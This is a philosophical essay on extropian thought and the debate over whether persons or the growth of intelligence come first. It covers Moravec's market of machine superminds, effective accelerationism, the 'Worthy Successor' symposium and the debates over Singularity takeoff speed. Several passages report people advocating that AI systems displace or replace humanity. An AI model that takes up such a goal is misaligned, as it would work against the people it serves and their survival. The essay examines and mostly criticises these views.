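The first premise has good support. In version 3.0 More wanted to remove limits because they stand in the way of "self-actualization and self-realization", and he hoped that people would "enjoy our lives ever more". *Hyperagency and Hope*, his abstract for a 2009 conference talk, describes the limits that transhumanists want to overcome as "unchosen". The word suggests that a limit is objectionable because it was forced on someone. A short life is bad for a man who wants to go on living, and by the same reasoning a person who prefers to keep an ordinary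 memory does nothing wrong.

More came close to the second premise in the letter, which describes people changing their motives in ways that "we, as individuals, deem healthy". His rule against final authorities also supports it, since he regarded handing over one's judgement to others as a common human weakness and made no exception for others who are much cleverer. If a superior mind said that humanity was obsolete, an extropian in More's sense would want to hear its reasons and then decide for himself.

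However, the conclusion doesn't yet follow, because people can judge a future they won't live to see, as they do when they plant trees. The woman who wants intelligence to fill the galaxy judges that a galaxy of improving machines would be progress even if no human survived. Although it takes a person to make that judgement now, it doesn't require anyone to be there later.

More's ban on coercion fills most of this gap. A person may welcome her own replacement, but she may not impose it on someone who wants to live, even if she claims it serves the good of the whole. This supports the narrower conclusion that nobody may pursue progress by destroying people without their consent.

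But suppose everyone did agree. Under the first amendment each person decides how long to live, and in time everyone might choose to stop living, leaving the galaxy to the machines. Since no one was coerced, a person-first reader who relied only on consent would have no objection. To call it a loss, he needs More's view of why death is bad, and must say that these people gave up something valuable even though they had a right to.

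The argument is also for protecting persons, not the human species. More wrote that transhumanists typically give similar status to creatures with "similar levels of sapience, sentience, and personhood", whether they are humans, animals, cyborgs, machines or aliens. He thought we owed no allegiance to human nature. So an intelligent machine that was a person would matter as a human does, and its flourishing would be progress too. But the person-first view forbids sacrificing existing people to create such a machine.

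### If every self is to be surpassed

Extropians wanted to improve themselves without limit, which raises a doubt about what they valued in their existing selves. If my future self will be wiser, kinder and cleverer, and the self after that better still, my present self may seem valuable only as raw material. Someone who puts growth first could then argue that the person-first view amounts to the growth-first view, since people who hold either view are willing to leave the present self behind.

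More addressed this under Self-Transformation, where he wrote that extropians seek to become better than they are "while affirming our current worth". He added that present self-esteem cannot mean self-satisfaction, because a probing mind can always imagine a better self. He kept the phrase about current worth in versions 2.6, 3.0 and 3.11, despite his other changes.

The two attitudes are compatible. A violinist can be proud of how she plays and still practise every day, and parents who want their child to learn don't love the child any less for being ignorant. More called human beings "glorious, yet deeply flawed" in his letter to nature. Perhaps people have worth because they can choose and improve, whatever standard they have reached. On this view, they have that worth before they make any improvement, and it doesn't pass to whichever mind is most advanced.

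This interpretation goes beyond what More wrote. He affirmed the present self's worth without explaining where that worth comes from, and his account of the self makes it harder to explain. In version 3.0 he wrote that people can direct themselves only once they have created a clear sense of self. If people make themselves in this way and then remake their motives and emotions, it is not obvious which self they were affirming.

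Among critics of transhumanism, the political philosopher Michael Sandel objected to "hyperagency", the ambition to remake nature, including human nature, to suit our own purposes. The bioethicist Leon Kass, who chaired President Bush's bioethics council, had related worries. More (2013), in *Hyperagency as a Core Attraction and Repellant for Transhumanism*, traced much of the resistance to a fear that human nature and personal identity would lose any stable form. He thought the same prospect of remaking ourselves explained why transhumanism attracts some people and repels others. More saw no reason to preserve human nature as such. The fear about identity is more serious, because the person-first view requires the person to survive the change, and deciding whether they do requires a theory of personal identity.

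The phrase "current worth" also leaves open how much the present self is worth compared with a better one. More's rule about status compares creatures with similar levels of personhood. If status rises with the level, posthumans would outrank us, just as an improved self would outrank the present one. A person-first reader could avoid this by treating personhood as a threshold above which everyone counts equally. That would fit the ban on coercion, which More applied to everyone regardless of intelligence. But the word "levels" suggests that personhood comes in degrees, and More did not settle the question in the chapter.

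### When one person's choice endangers others

The remaining difficulty comes from the freedom itself. An extropian was to accept the result of an experiment on himself, judge the risks for himself, and resist anyone who tried to impose a different judgement of what is safe. This works well for a man who takes an untested memory drug at home, because he chose the risk and has no one else to blame if it harms him.

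If he instead altered the bacteria in his gut to extend his life, the bacteria might spread to his neighbours. He would have evaluated and accepted that risk, but they would not have. They could object that More also told extropians to respect the self-direction of others, which his experiment overrides. He could reply that they are imposing their own judgement of safety on him, which More condemned. Version 3.0 supports both arguments. If the bacteria killed any of his neighbours, his taking responsibility afterwards would do little for them.

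In 2003 More qualified his position, rejecting coercion of "mature, sound minds outside the realm of self-protection". The neighbours may therefore use force to protect themselves, and the ban no longer covers children or people whose minds are unsound. The exception for self-protection is an improvement, since almost nobody believes that people must wait to be infected before they can defend themselves. But More did not say how probable or how grave a danger must be before self-protection begins, or who decides. If any small chance of harm is enough, the neighbours could forbid nearly every experiment, but if they have to wait for proof, they may get it too late to protect themselves.

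The reference to sound minds is a particular problem for transhumanism, because extropians wanted people to reshape their own motives and emotions. A man who removed his capacity for guilt might consider the result healthy, and under the letter's terms he is the judge of that. Other people might think he had become dangerous or was no longer of sound mind, and then the ban on coercion would stop protecting him. But they would be judging his new mind by the standards of unmodified minds, which extropians didn't regard as final.

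More reserved a right in the letter to make further amendments "collectively and individually", but he did not explain what would happen to a minority that objected to a collective amendment. When he reposted the letter in 2009, a reader named Max King predicted a "bizarrely heterogeneous population" and asked what role or status ordinary humans would have in it.

More's remarks on the foundation of rights suggest one way to approach these cases. More (2008) dismissed natural rights as "a big mess", although he thought they captured some of our intuitions. He also disagreed with the utilitarian view that having feelings is enough to give a being rights. He preferred a contractarian foundation, in which rights come from terms people have reason to agree to. Contractarianism had long been part of the extropian background. The reading lists in versions 2.6 and 3.0 both include *Morals by Agreement*,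 in which the philosopher David Gauthier tries to derive morality from bargaining between rational, self-interested people.

A contractarian would ask which risks people have reason to let one another run. People accept the danger of other people's cars because they want to drive too, and they might accept some danger from other people's enhancements for the same reason. But this reasoning depends on people needing one another's cooperation. Once one person has become far more powerful than the rest, he gains little by keeping the bargain and they can't make him keep it, so they would have to agree on the terms and secure them before anyone became that powerful. The Extropian Principles contain no such terms, though Max More returned to the problem of risk in 2004 with the proactionary principle.

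## The view that the growth of intelligence comes first

The growth-first view starts from evolution, whereas the person-first view starts from what people want for themselves. Max More's early definition of transhumanism, which he wrote in 1990 and quoted again in his 2013 chapter, also starts from evolution. Under this definition, transhumanist philosophies seek "the continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life" beyond its present human form and limits, by means of science and technology. According to the introductory website *What is Transhumanism?*, the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ based its own formal definition on More's.

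This definition does not mention persons. It uses the word "human" only to describe the form and limits that intelligent life should leave behind, so a machine that was not a continuation of any person could carry on the process, provided it counted as life. More added that "life-promoting principles and values" should guide the process, and readers who put persons first will cite that clause. But promoting life in general is compatible with destroying particular living things.

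The definition dates from the same year as More's essay "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy", which he published in the sixth issue of *Extropy* alongside an early version of the Principles. The introduction to a later talk by More, *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress*, relates the essay to religion, atheism and the search for meaning. More thought that religion had given people a purpose but had done too much harm. In version 2.6 of the Principles he wrote that it had also suppressed intelligence and stifled progress. The evolution of intelligence is an obvious candidate to take religion's place, since it is larger than any person, began long before us and could continue long after us.

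More called death the greatest evil in a passage that *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quotes without a source, and which probably comes from the 1990 essay. He wrote that death does not stop the progress of intelligent beings taken together, "but it obliterates the individual". He thought no philosophy could truly satisfy anyone if it glorified that progress and left each individual to rot.

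The man whose definition best supports the growth-first view also stated one of the main objections to it. But he granted the view's factual claim that intelligence can go on advancing while every individual dies, and he called such a philosophy unsatisfying, which is weaker than calling it false. A growth-first reader can reply that she never claimed her view was satisfying.

### From molecules to minds

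Under the first principle in version 3.0, More wrote that lifeless matter on the early Earth combined into the first molecules that could copy themselves, and that evolution then produced more complex organisms with more intelligent brains. Single cells had only direct chemical responses, later animals had sensation and perception, and the neocortex made conscious learning and experiment possible. Progress became much faster with humans, because they could form concepts and apply science to their own condition. Extropians wanted to "sustain and quicken this evolutionary process", which More had called a process "of expanding extropy" in version 2.6.

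If evolution was already expanding extropy, then extropy grew for billions of years before there were any persons. No animal lived through the change from one stage to the next, and most species died out. Anyone who thinks the whole ascent was good must think so even though nobody survived it. A reader who puts growth first then asks why the standard should change when the stage that has to give way is ours.

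There are two replies. One is that a person can live through a stage, as a teenager does. More wrote of "our animal heritage and our posthuman future", and under his programme the people now living would themselves change, which is not how biological evolution has ever worked. The other is that More followed only one branch of the evolutionary tree. Bacteria never developed brains, and they thrive. Evolution as a whole does not obviously favour minds, so anyone who calls the human branch an ascent must already value minds, perhaps because persons have them.

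In 1998 More cut the words about expanding extropy and, in the same revision, added the sentence calling humanity a transitory stage in the development of intelligence. The cut counts against the view that the growth of intelligence comes first, while the addition supports it. In the talk he did explain another revision, saying he had given up the name Boundless Expansion because it sounded like paving over the universe. He evidently didn't want readers to picture growth as destroying whatever is in its way.

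### Hans Moravec and the pigs

Hans Moravec offered them roughly that picture. The early FAQ recommended his book *Mind Children*, and version 3.0 included it among the ten titles to read first. More warned there that listing a book did not imply full agreement. But he had reviewed *Mind Children* in the second issue of *Extropy*, under his birth name, and Moravec had given the keynote at the first Extro conference. Goertzel called Moravec an "Extropian stalwart and hero".

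Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) gave the movement its most detailed account of a future that belongs to intelligence and not to humans. It appeared in *Extropy* in March 1993. According to Reboil's list of contents, the same issue carried More's essay "Technological Self-Transformation: Expanding Personal Extropy". The issue therefore contained both views, though neither author was answering the other.

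Moravec began with space. Human bodies evolved for Earth and do badly elsewhere, whereas machines had already gone farther and seen more. He expected organisations of ever cleverer robots to settle the universe. As the empty frontier shrank, they would compete by making better use of the matter they already had, until most activity was computation. He called the result a cyberspace, and estimated how much it could hold:

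- A human brain takes fewer than 10¹⁵ bits to store. A body and its surroundings take about a thousand times more, so a person with an immediate environment needs about 10¹⁸ bits, and a city of a million people needs 10²⁴.
- The solar system contains about 10⁵⁶ atoms. If every hundred atoms stored one bit, it would hold 10⁵⁴ bits, which is enough for 10³⁰ cities. There are only about 10²² stars in the visible universe.
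- With 10¹¹ stars in a galaxy and 10¹¹ galaxies, Moravec arrived at room for 10⁵¹ cities. His own figures multiply to 10⁵², but a factor of ten makes no difference to the argument.

People could enter this world gradually. They would first operate distant robot bodies through a harness that controlled everything they sensed, then connect their nerves directly to the machinery, then replace their failing brain tissue piece by piece with electronics. Moravec thought their thoughts and awareness would continue throughout. But they would still need a simulated body, because the mind depends on its senses. He noted that people in sensory deprivation tanks start to hallucinate after about twelve hours.

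Moravec imagined programs that, like a chess program, needed no body, but had become as clever as people in business, physics and art. They would trade their work for memory and computing time, and any mind that failed to earn enough would shrink and disappear. He compared a human mind in such a market to someone in a deep-sea diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. On his storage figures, a person with a simulated body and surroundings would have to keep earning a thousand times more memory than the mind itself takes up.

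A few humans might make a living from human-flavoured art. The rest would be tempted to economise. They would drop the simulated body first, then the parts of the mind that interpret the senses, and finally replace their innermost mental processes with programs bought from the AIs. Moravec concluded that the resulting mind, however wonderful, "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

Nobody in this story uses force. Every step is a voluntary purchase by someone improving himself, in the kind of unplanned market that the Principles then recommended. This makes it a harder case for the person-first view than a robot uprising would be, because the ban on coercion does not rule it out. It is also unclear whether the final mind is a successor rather than the same person. Moravec denied only that it would be human, and an overlapping chain of memories and intentions might still connect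 it to the person who began, depending on how much of himself he gave up at each step.

He thought the superminds would be as far above human concerns as we are above those of bacteria. As a strange consolation, he closed by suggesting that they might occasionally think about the past so vividly that the people they remembered would live again inside a simulation. He thought the present moment was almost certainly one of these replays. He wrote that we can't tell and can "only wallow in the scenery", which explains the pigs in the title.

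### How extropians took him

The next issue of *Extropy* contained no listed reply to the article. The email list was livelier, though it is hard to connect particular messages to the article. In July 1993, four months after it appeared, a member complained in the *Extropians Digest* (1993) of "near-luddite" anxiety about competing with robots. The member didn't mention Moravec, but the complaint suggests that some extropians were already worried about being outcompeted, and that at least one other found this embarrassing in a movement devoted to progress.

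Moravec went on to make the case to a wider public in an interview with Charles Platt, a journalist and novelist who had also written for *Extropy*. In Platt's profile, *Superhumanism*, Moravec predicted that robots would be as intelligent as people by 2040 and would then displace us as the dominant form of life. This didn't worry him, because he thought they would love us. He wondered whether anyone wanted thousands more years of the same human soap opera, and complained that people live just long enough to start working things out before their brains deteriorate. Max More made much the same complaint in his 1999 letter to Mother Nature, but he wanted to repair people rather than see robots displace them.

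A review that someone forwarded to the list in 1997 under the heading *FYI:psychoceramics* describes a gentler outcome, from Moravec's *Mind Age*. Most humans are content to live in idleness while the robots work, and an adventurous few move into robot bodies or cyberspace. Even the robot superminds eventually become obsolete, when the universe turns into a thinking thing. Moravec thus left room for people to share in the growth, but he expected few to do so and did not treat their absence as a loss to the process.

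The clearest defence of his outlook on the list came in January 2001, when Hal Finney replied to Jim Fehlinger. Fehlinger had written that some extropians could calmly contemplate events that would horrify most people. He gave the example of the young Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he said had often claimed that humanity's fate was of no consequence once it had given birth to a superintelligence. Finney answered that it didn't much matter to him whether our descendants were "meat or metal". People accept that they will die and their children will live on, he argued, so they shouldn't be horrified if their machines live on. He thought that anyone who honours the children of the body but fears the children of the mind must love bodies and hate minds. He attributed the difference in feeling to evolution and culture, which make us see a baby as cute and a robot as a soulless monstrosity.

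Finney was right that not being flesh is a poor reason to disown an heir, and extropians who hoped to upload themselves could hardly object to machines on that ground. But his comparison with children relied on people accepting that they will die and leave the world to their children, and extropians did not accept that. Many had paid to have their bodies frozen because having children was not enough for them. At most, the argument shows that machines would be no worse as heirs than children are, not that people should be content to have heirs instead of living on themselves. The comparison also leaves out the worry that robots might cause people's deaths, whereas children don't usually cause their parents' deaths.

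Fehlinger replied the same day, saying that Moravec himself painted "some pretty scary pictures". In *Robot*, the sequel to *Mind Children*, Moravec suggested that ordinary humans might protect themselves by requiring anyone who wanted to grow beyond a certain limit to resign from the human race, take a severance payment and leave for space. A member supplied the relevant passages from the book in another thread, "Disquieting transhumanism". In them, Moravec wrote that Earth's garden would belong to the meek, and that "those who would eat of the tree of knowledge must be banished".

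Another member defended these passages as a logical extrapolation of which niches might exist and who might fill them. The member wrote that the passages left room for contracts and agreements, and that the situation was not very different from many periods of human history. Humans, the member added, often strip one another of their assets, "although we usually stop short of killing the person". The member was defending Moravec as a forecaster, and neither this message nor Finney's shows how many members would have welcomed the future he forecast. The surviving exchanges suggest that members argued about Moravec more than they followed him.

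### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced a new ideology, effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Several people who read the tweet asked what it meant. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, describes e/acc as a corrective to years of gloom in Silicon Valley. Jezos is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who runs a computing company.

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon argued from physics to politics. He started with Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, according to which matter supplied with energy tends to rearrange itself to capture and use up that energy. Verdon inferred that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy, the energy available to do work, and turns it into entropy. In his account, life copies itself because more copies do this faster. Intelligence helps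 living things find resources more quickly than evolution could, and consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale.

Verdon extended the argument to society. He described companies and states as "meta-organisms" made up of many agents, and capitalism as a form of intelligence because it moves resources to whichever of them are most useful to civilisation. He also applied a theorem of the statistician Ronald Fisher, which holds that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to how much fitness varies within it. In his view, regulators slow everything down because they suppress variation and use models too simple for a chaotic system. He concluded that people should follow and assist the "will of the universe", which he said favours larger and smarter civilisations.

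The first step claims more than the physics supports. The result he relied on, associated with the physicists Jarzynski and Crooks, compares a process with its own reverse. If a process produces an amount of entropy ΔS, then

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k),

where k is Boltzmann's constant. The more entropy a process produces, the less likely it is to run backwards, which is why a burnt log never reassembles. It does not follow that of all possible futures the one that produces the most entropy is the most likely. And producing entropy is a poor guide to intelligence anyway. A forest fire uses up free energy much faster than the forest did, or than the biologists who studied it.

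Partway through, Verdon also changed what was being increased. In the opening notes, life turns free energy into entropy, but by the time he reached the will of the universe, civilisations were turning free energy into "utility", which is not a physical quantity. Even if the theory were sound, it would only predict what will happen, which gives nobody a reason to help it happen. A reader made this point under the post with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer, saying that the universe wills her body to become nutrients for younger living things.

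Much of this would have been familiar to readers of the Extropians list. More made the same argument against planners under Spontaneous Order in version 2.6, and David Krieger made a similar point about variation in the early FAQ. E/acc also shares the extropians' optimism and their wish to expand into space. Verdon named his company Extropic, the adjective More had defined in version 3.11. But the only philosopher Verdon credited for his view of capitalism was Nick Land, whose writings founded an earlier accelerationism. It is harder to show that e/acc borrowed from the extropians than that the two resemble each other.

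Verdon presented himself as departing from transhumanism. He wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". He considered himself a post-humanist because he thought consciousness and intelligence would have to move into non-biological matter to reach the stars. He compared the insistence on a human future to the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, and argued that we would not exist if each of our ancestral species had been afraid of its evolutionary offshoots. More had drawn the same argument from the history of life, but Verdon stated its conclusion openly.

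Verdon exaggerated how much he differed from the extropians on biology. More didn't think we owed allegiance to human nature either, and extropians had hoped since the 1980s to run their minds on computers. They differed over whether the individual person had to survive the change. Verdon's notes leave out longer lives, which More put into every version of his first principle, and any idea of directing or improving oneself. Verdon wanted people to be free to experiment because this produces variation. That reason no longer applies where compulsion would produce more variation, whereas More's ban on coercion would still apply there.

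They differed over faith as well. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Verdon describes e/acc as a "meta-religion". In his notes, he asks for faith in the process of adaptation and in its limit, the "technocapital singularity". More had based Practical Optimism on rejecting faith in external forces, and a will of the universe looks very much like such a force. More also found the Singularity "a little bit too 'singular'" and expected surges of rapid growth that would eventually tail off.

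On 2 November 2024, Max More announced an essay on effective accelerationism (e/acc) in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. In 2025 he began a series on the Singularity with pieces titled "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity", which fit his older doubts about a single leap.

Other extropians sympathized with e/acc. Giulio Prisco, who had discovered extropy in the 1990s, still called himself an extropian. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), he wrote that e/acc gave him "similar vibes", and that he had looked for reasons not to adopt the label and found none so far. He agreed that people should align themselves with the will of the universe and that minds would eventually need new physical forms. But he thought explaining how life and consciousness arise would require new physics, and he wanted humans themselves to settle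 the solar system this century, to keep the spirit alive.

Prisco's version of e/acc included extropian topics that Verdon's notes left out. He granted that the movement was mostly about AI for the moment, but said it was really about everything the extropians used to discuss, including biotechnology and mind uploading. Its libertarianism did not trouble him, since he was a radical libertarian at heart, though more moderate in practice. One of his readers liked most of the goals but would not use the label, because it seemed to require utilitarianism and the reader preferred virtue ethics. Extropians have the same reason to hesitate, since More described extropian morality as a set of qualities for people to acquire.

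Verdon thought nobody needed to fear "zombie" minds, meaning intelligent systems with no experience, because conscious ones would outcompete them. He gave no evidence for this, and his claim that consciousness appears at a certain scale assumes most of what he needed to show. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) had already described the opposite possibility, with scenarios in which unguided evolution goes on producing complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating the kinds of being that give it value. Moravec's market shows how that could happen, since whatever doesn't pay its way disappears and conscious experience might not be profitable.

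### The worthy successor

The growth-first view also had supporters in Silicon Valley with no obvious link to either movement. According to Vox, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk objected to letting digital minds take over. Others shared Page's opinion. In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them.

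Faggella based his case on consciousness. He told the audience that the capacity for experience might be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry consciousness much further, and have kinds of bliss and moral value that humans can't imagine, he thought we should let it. Preserving the species as it is, he argued, would tie our moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes".

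Faggella's position is more careful than Verdon's, because Verdon predicted that the winning minds would be conscious, while Faggella held that they would be worthy only if they were. He also departed from More's 1998 definition of extropy, which a machine that felt nothing could fully satisfy. Person-first readers might agree with Faggella about the flame, since experience is what they fear losing when they die. But they would add that the torches are people, and that passing the flame on does nothing for a person who dies.

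Vox's reporter objected that humans are valuable to themselves, which is a good answer to anyone who claims to rank species from a cosmic point of view. The reporter also objected that value is always value *to* someone. This is less of a problem for Faggella, because a conscious machine would be someone too. But he still needs a way to tell whether a machine is conscious before people hand over to it, because handing over to one that isn't would put out the flame he wants to protect.

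Such an event can make the movement seem more influential than it is. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that influence American policy, and the reporter took this as evidence of growing influence. But people go to symposia for many reasons, and at least one speaker, the former member of Congress Brad Carson, went to disagree. He argued that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

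Those who did disagree with Carson wanted different things. Some were transhumanists, who hoped that a version of humanity would go on, with longer lives, better minds and eventually uploading. Others were posthumanists, who wanted descendants that leave humanity behind. A biologist hoped to merge people with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution and ours, though he expected only a select group to make the transition and everyone else to be replaced. Views within e/acc vary in a similar way. In Verdon's notes, no human has to benefit, whereas the investor Marc Andreessen, who listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", argued in a 2023 manifesto that markets and machines serve people.

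A researcher from a large AI company went furthest. He said that humans need not survive at all, and told the reporter that on the cosmic level he was "okay with it". He reasoned that the human spirit would live on because AI systems learn from human writing. But a library also preserves the human spirit in that sense. No one's memories, intentions and character continue in a system trained on the writing of millions of people, so by the test of psychological continuity these machines would be successors to humans rather than a continuation of them.

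## The view that people will keep pace by merging with machines

Most extropians never chose between persons and progress, because they expected people to become the superhuman minds. As machines improved, people would improve too, first with drugs and software, then with computers wired into their brains, and perhaps in the end by uploading. People who wanted to live for a thousand years would then be part of the intelligence filling the galaxy, and intelligence would grow without successors replacing humans.

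In 1998, More wrote that he looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself, if he survived that long.

The hope of keeping pace by merging with machines depends on three things. Enhancement has to arrive before machines are so far ahead that people have nothing to add. Markets have to spread it, because otherwise a few people become superhuman and everyone else has to live with them as well as with the machines. And the lead of any single AI has to stay small enough that it doesn't determine everyone's future before they can catch up. Slow progress in AI would help with all three by leaving time for implants to improve, prices to fall and rivals to catch up.

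### The 1998 discussion of Vinge's Singularity

In *Technological Singularity*, a reprinted essay from 1993, Vinge (2013) compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the human era to end shortly afterwards.

Robin Hanson thought this idea had started thousands of conversations but received hardly any critical examination. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen people contributed, including More, Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the science-fiction writers David Brin and Gregory Benford. Moravec, Drexler and Minsky were invited but did not contribute. Vinge replied to the comments, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list.

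In a discussion recorded in posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge reduced his claim to two points. Superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some years, and it would bring forms of progress harder to understand than past ones. Both points leave open whether people or machines become superhuman. Vinge's essay had named several routes to it, including AI and "IA", the amplification of human intelligence by computers.

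He also ranked the possible outcomes by likelihood, though he called betting on them foolish. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff, meaning a sudden leap to far superhuman ability, in networks of many small processors. The second most likely was that no Singularity happens, because nobody learns to manage complex software. He ranked the amplification of human minds only third, tied with "Metaman", a gentle change in which humanity and its machines form a single larger being.

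*A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprints eight comments, including one by More, who expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that far superior minds would quickly follow. A faster mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Human cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not made anyone much cleverer, so he saw no reason to expect more of machines at the same level. Even if a superintelligence appeared suddenly, it would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, who would work at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became visible.

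He thought superintelligence would most likely come from better integration of people and machines. He also argued that one advanced AI would make little difference in a world with billions of augmented people. This argument is partly circular, because it relies on augmented people to keep an AI from getting far ahead of them, but people have time to augment themselves only if no AI has already done so.

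Hanson replied, on more strictly economic grounds, that people make the easiest improvements first, so getting smarter becomes progressively harder. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating, and better design tools had made engineers more capable without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In his view, faster thinking would cause a one-time jump in output, not permanently faster growth, though he granted that growth seems to speed up as the world economy gets larger.

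He called an example by Yudkowsky the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. Suppose that researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that the researchers then become programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

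In Yudkowsky's example, computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Hanson objected that the number of people working on hardware had grown over half a century without shortening the doubling time in proportion. According to a summary by Riley Harris, the philosopher David Thorstad later argued similarly that chips improved only because of ever more research effort. Yudkowsky answered Hanson that his example was an illustration and not a plausible forecast, but he thought the real process would be faster because the example left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He answered More at greater length in *Singularity Analysis*, which relies on the details of a particular design for a self-improving "seed AI".

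*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds that growth becomes infinite only if the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the loop of improvement, rapidly approaches zero. In Yudkowsky's example it halves every time. If building and testing a new chip always takes at least a month, growth never becomes infinite, but a doubling every month would still leave people behind nearly as surely.

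Hanson himself didn't expect the future to be slow. He granted that if computers came to dominate the economy and went on improving at the usual rate, output might double every two years, or grow by about 41 per cent a year. He doubted that this was fast enough for Vinge. In *Singularity*, a message to the list, he wrote that the essential difference between Vinge's view and the accepted one was timing, a few years instead of a billion.

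Other members asked how the change would look to the people going through it. Michael Lorrey thought a Singularity was like a horizon, always ahead, because people who became more intelligent would also see further. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman might see it that way. But Lorrey's image implied that they would still be the same person, and Vinge doubted this if the change was large or fast enough. He compared it to an embryo becoming a child. One could say the embryo had merely improved, but that seemed inadequate to him.

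But the comparison is unfair to an adult who changes slowly, because an embryo has no memories or intentions to carry forward. Psychological continuity could survive many small steps. Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko went further in his comment, calling extreme improvement "death forward" because it destroys most of what a person identifies with. He advised people to think of themselves as processes rather than fixed things. A reader who puts growth first can accept this readily, but the man who paid to have his body frozen would want to know how much of him would remain.

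### Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would produce things that copy themselves beyond anyone's control, and he wanted people to relinquish the most dangerous research. More replied with "Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future". He thought relinquishment would fail because somebody would carry on regardless, and that it was wrong because it would also mean giving up cures for disease and ageing.

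Joy had considered merging with machines and rejected it. He doubted that people who downloaded themselves into their technology would still be themselves, or even human. Max More did not mind if people stopped being human, but the person-first view depends on their remaining themselves. Joy's doubt is therefore the same as Vinge's, and the benefits of medicine don't resolve it.

Two years later, in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More and Kurzweil compared their expectations. More distinguished three meanings of "Singularity". The first was a wall, a date beyond which nobody can predict anything, sometimes put at around 2035. He noted that this could also be a horizon, which gets closer as progress accelerates but recedes as people advance. The second was the "AI-Singularity", which he also named after Moravec, in which AIs improve themselves and leave people behind. The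 third was a surge, a rapid but continuous passage into a posthuman condition. People could be at different stages of it at the same time, and More thought it fairly likely that they would achieve very long lives before superintelligence.

The argument that people will keep pace by merging with machines fits easily only with a Singularity that is a surge in progress. If the Singularity is a wall beyond which prediction fails, nobody can know whether people will keep pace. In an AI-Singularity, people fall behind unless the machines choose to bring them along.

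Kurzweil also expected people to merge with AI, but much faster. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that the twenty-first century will see "20,000 years of progress" at today's rate, and his forecast that people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045. For that to happen, the medical side of the merger would have to accelerate as much as the computing side. A fast designer might produce a better chip in a day, but finding out whether an implant is safe after five years takes five years.

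### How fast AI is moving

More returned to the subject in "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", published on 22 June 2025. Eleven days earlier, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Clark (2025) had forwarded to a mailing list the opening of an article in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that "the takeoff has started".

More's essay expands on his 1998 comment. Factories took a long time to reorganise around electricity, and offices around personal computers. Software for sharing customer information works only if salespeople trust one another enough to give up their leads. Regulations differ between countries, and many people distrust new technology. "The Non-Singular Singularity" followed on 24 August. In it, More distinguished accelerating change from an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon, and asked whether people could keep the first and avoid the other two.

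A commenter asked whether change was accelerating at all, since American productivity grew by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020. More, who almost certainly wrote the reply, agreed that growth had shown no sign of speeding up so far but said AI might change this. The figures end before current AI systems existed, so they can't show how those systems will affect productivity.

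Measurements of what AI systems can do give less support to More's view. The research organisation METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, a sixtyfold increase in under two and a half years. METR later lowered its recent values by up to a fifth, and by May 2026 the best model had passed sixteen hours, beyond which METR considers its tasks unreliable. The tasks mostly involve software, so these figures exaggerate how much of a person's job a model could take over.

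Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* it found that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. In its later data, the score rises steadily by around 14 points a year. This looks more like a single surge than an explosion, in which growth would keep accelerating.

In his reply to More, Vinge had suggested another sign to watch for. Without a Singularity, he imagined, the effectiveness of software would rise only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each two-year doubling of hardware would then add the same small amount, and large systems would keep failing. A sign that the Singularity was coming would be programmers giving up exact engineering for unpredictable, almost biological methods. Developers now train their largest models on data instead of writing them line by line, which fits that description.

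In Giulio Prisco's *A conversation with Max More*, More still doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing soon, and expects adoption to follow a slow S-curve. Prisco found the extropians' timelines unrealistic in the 1990s, but recent progress in AI has made him far more optimistic.

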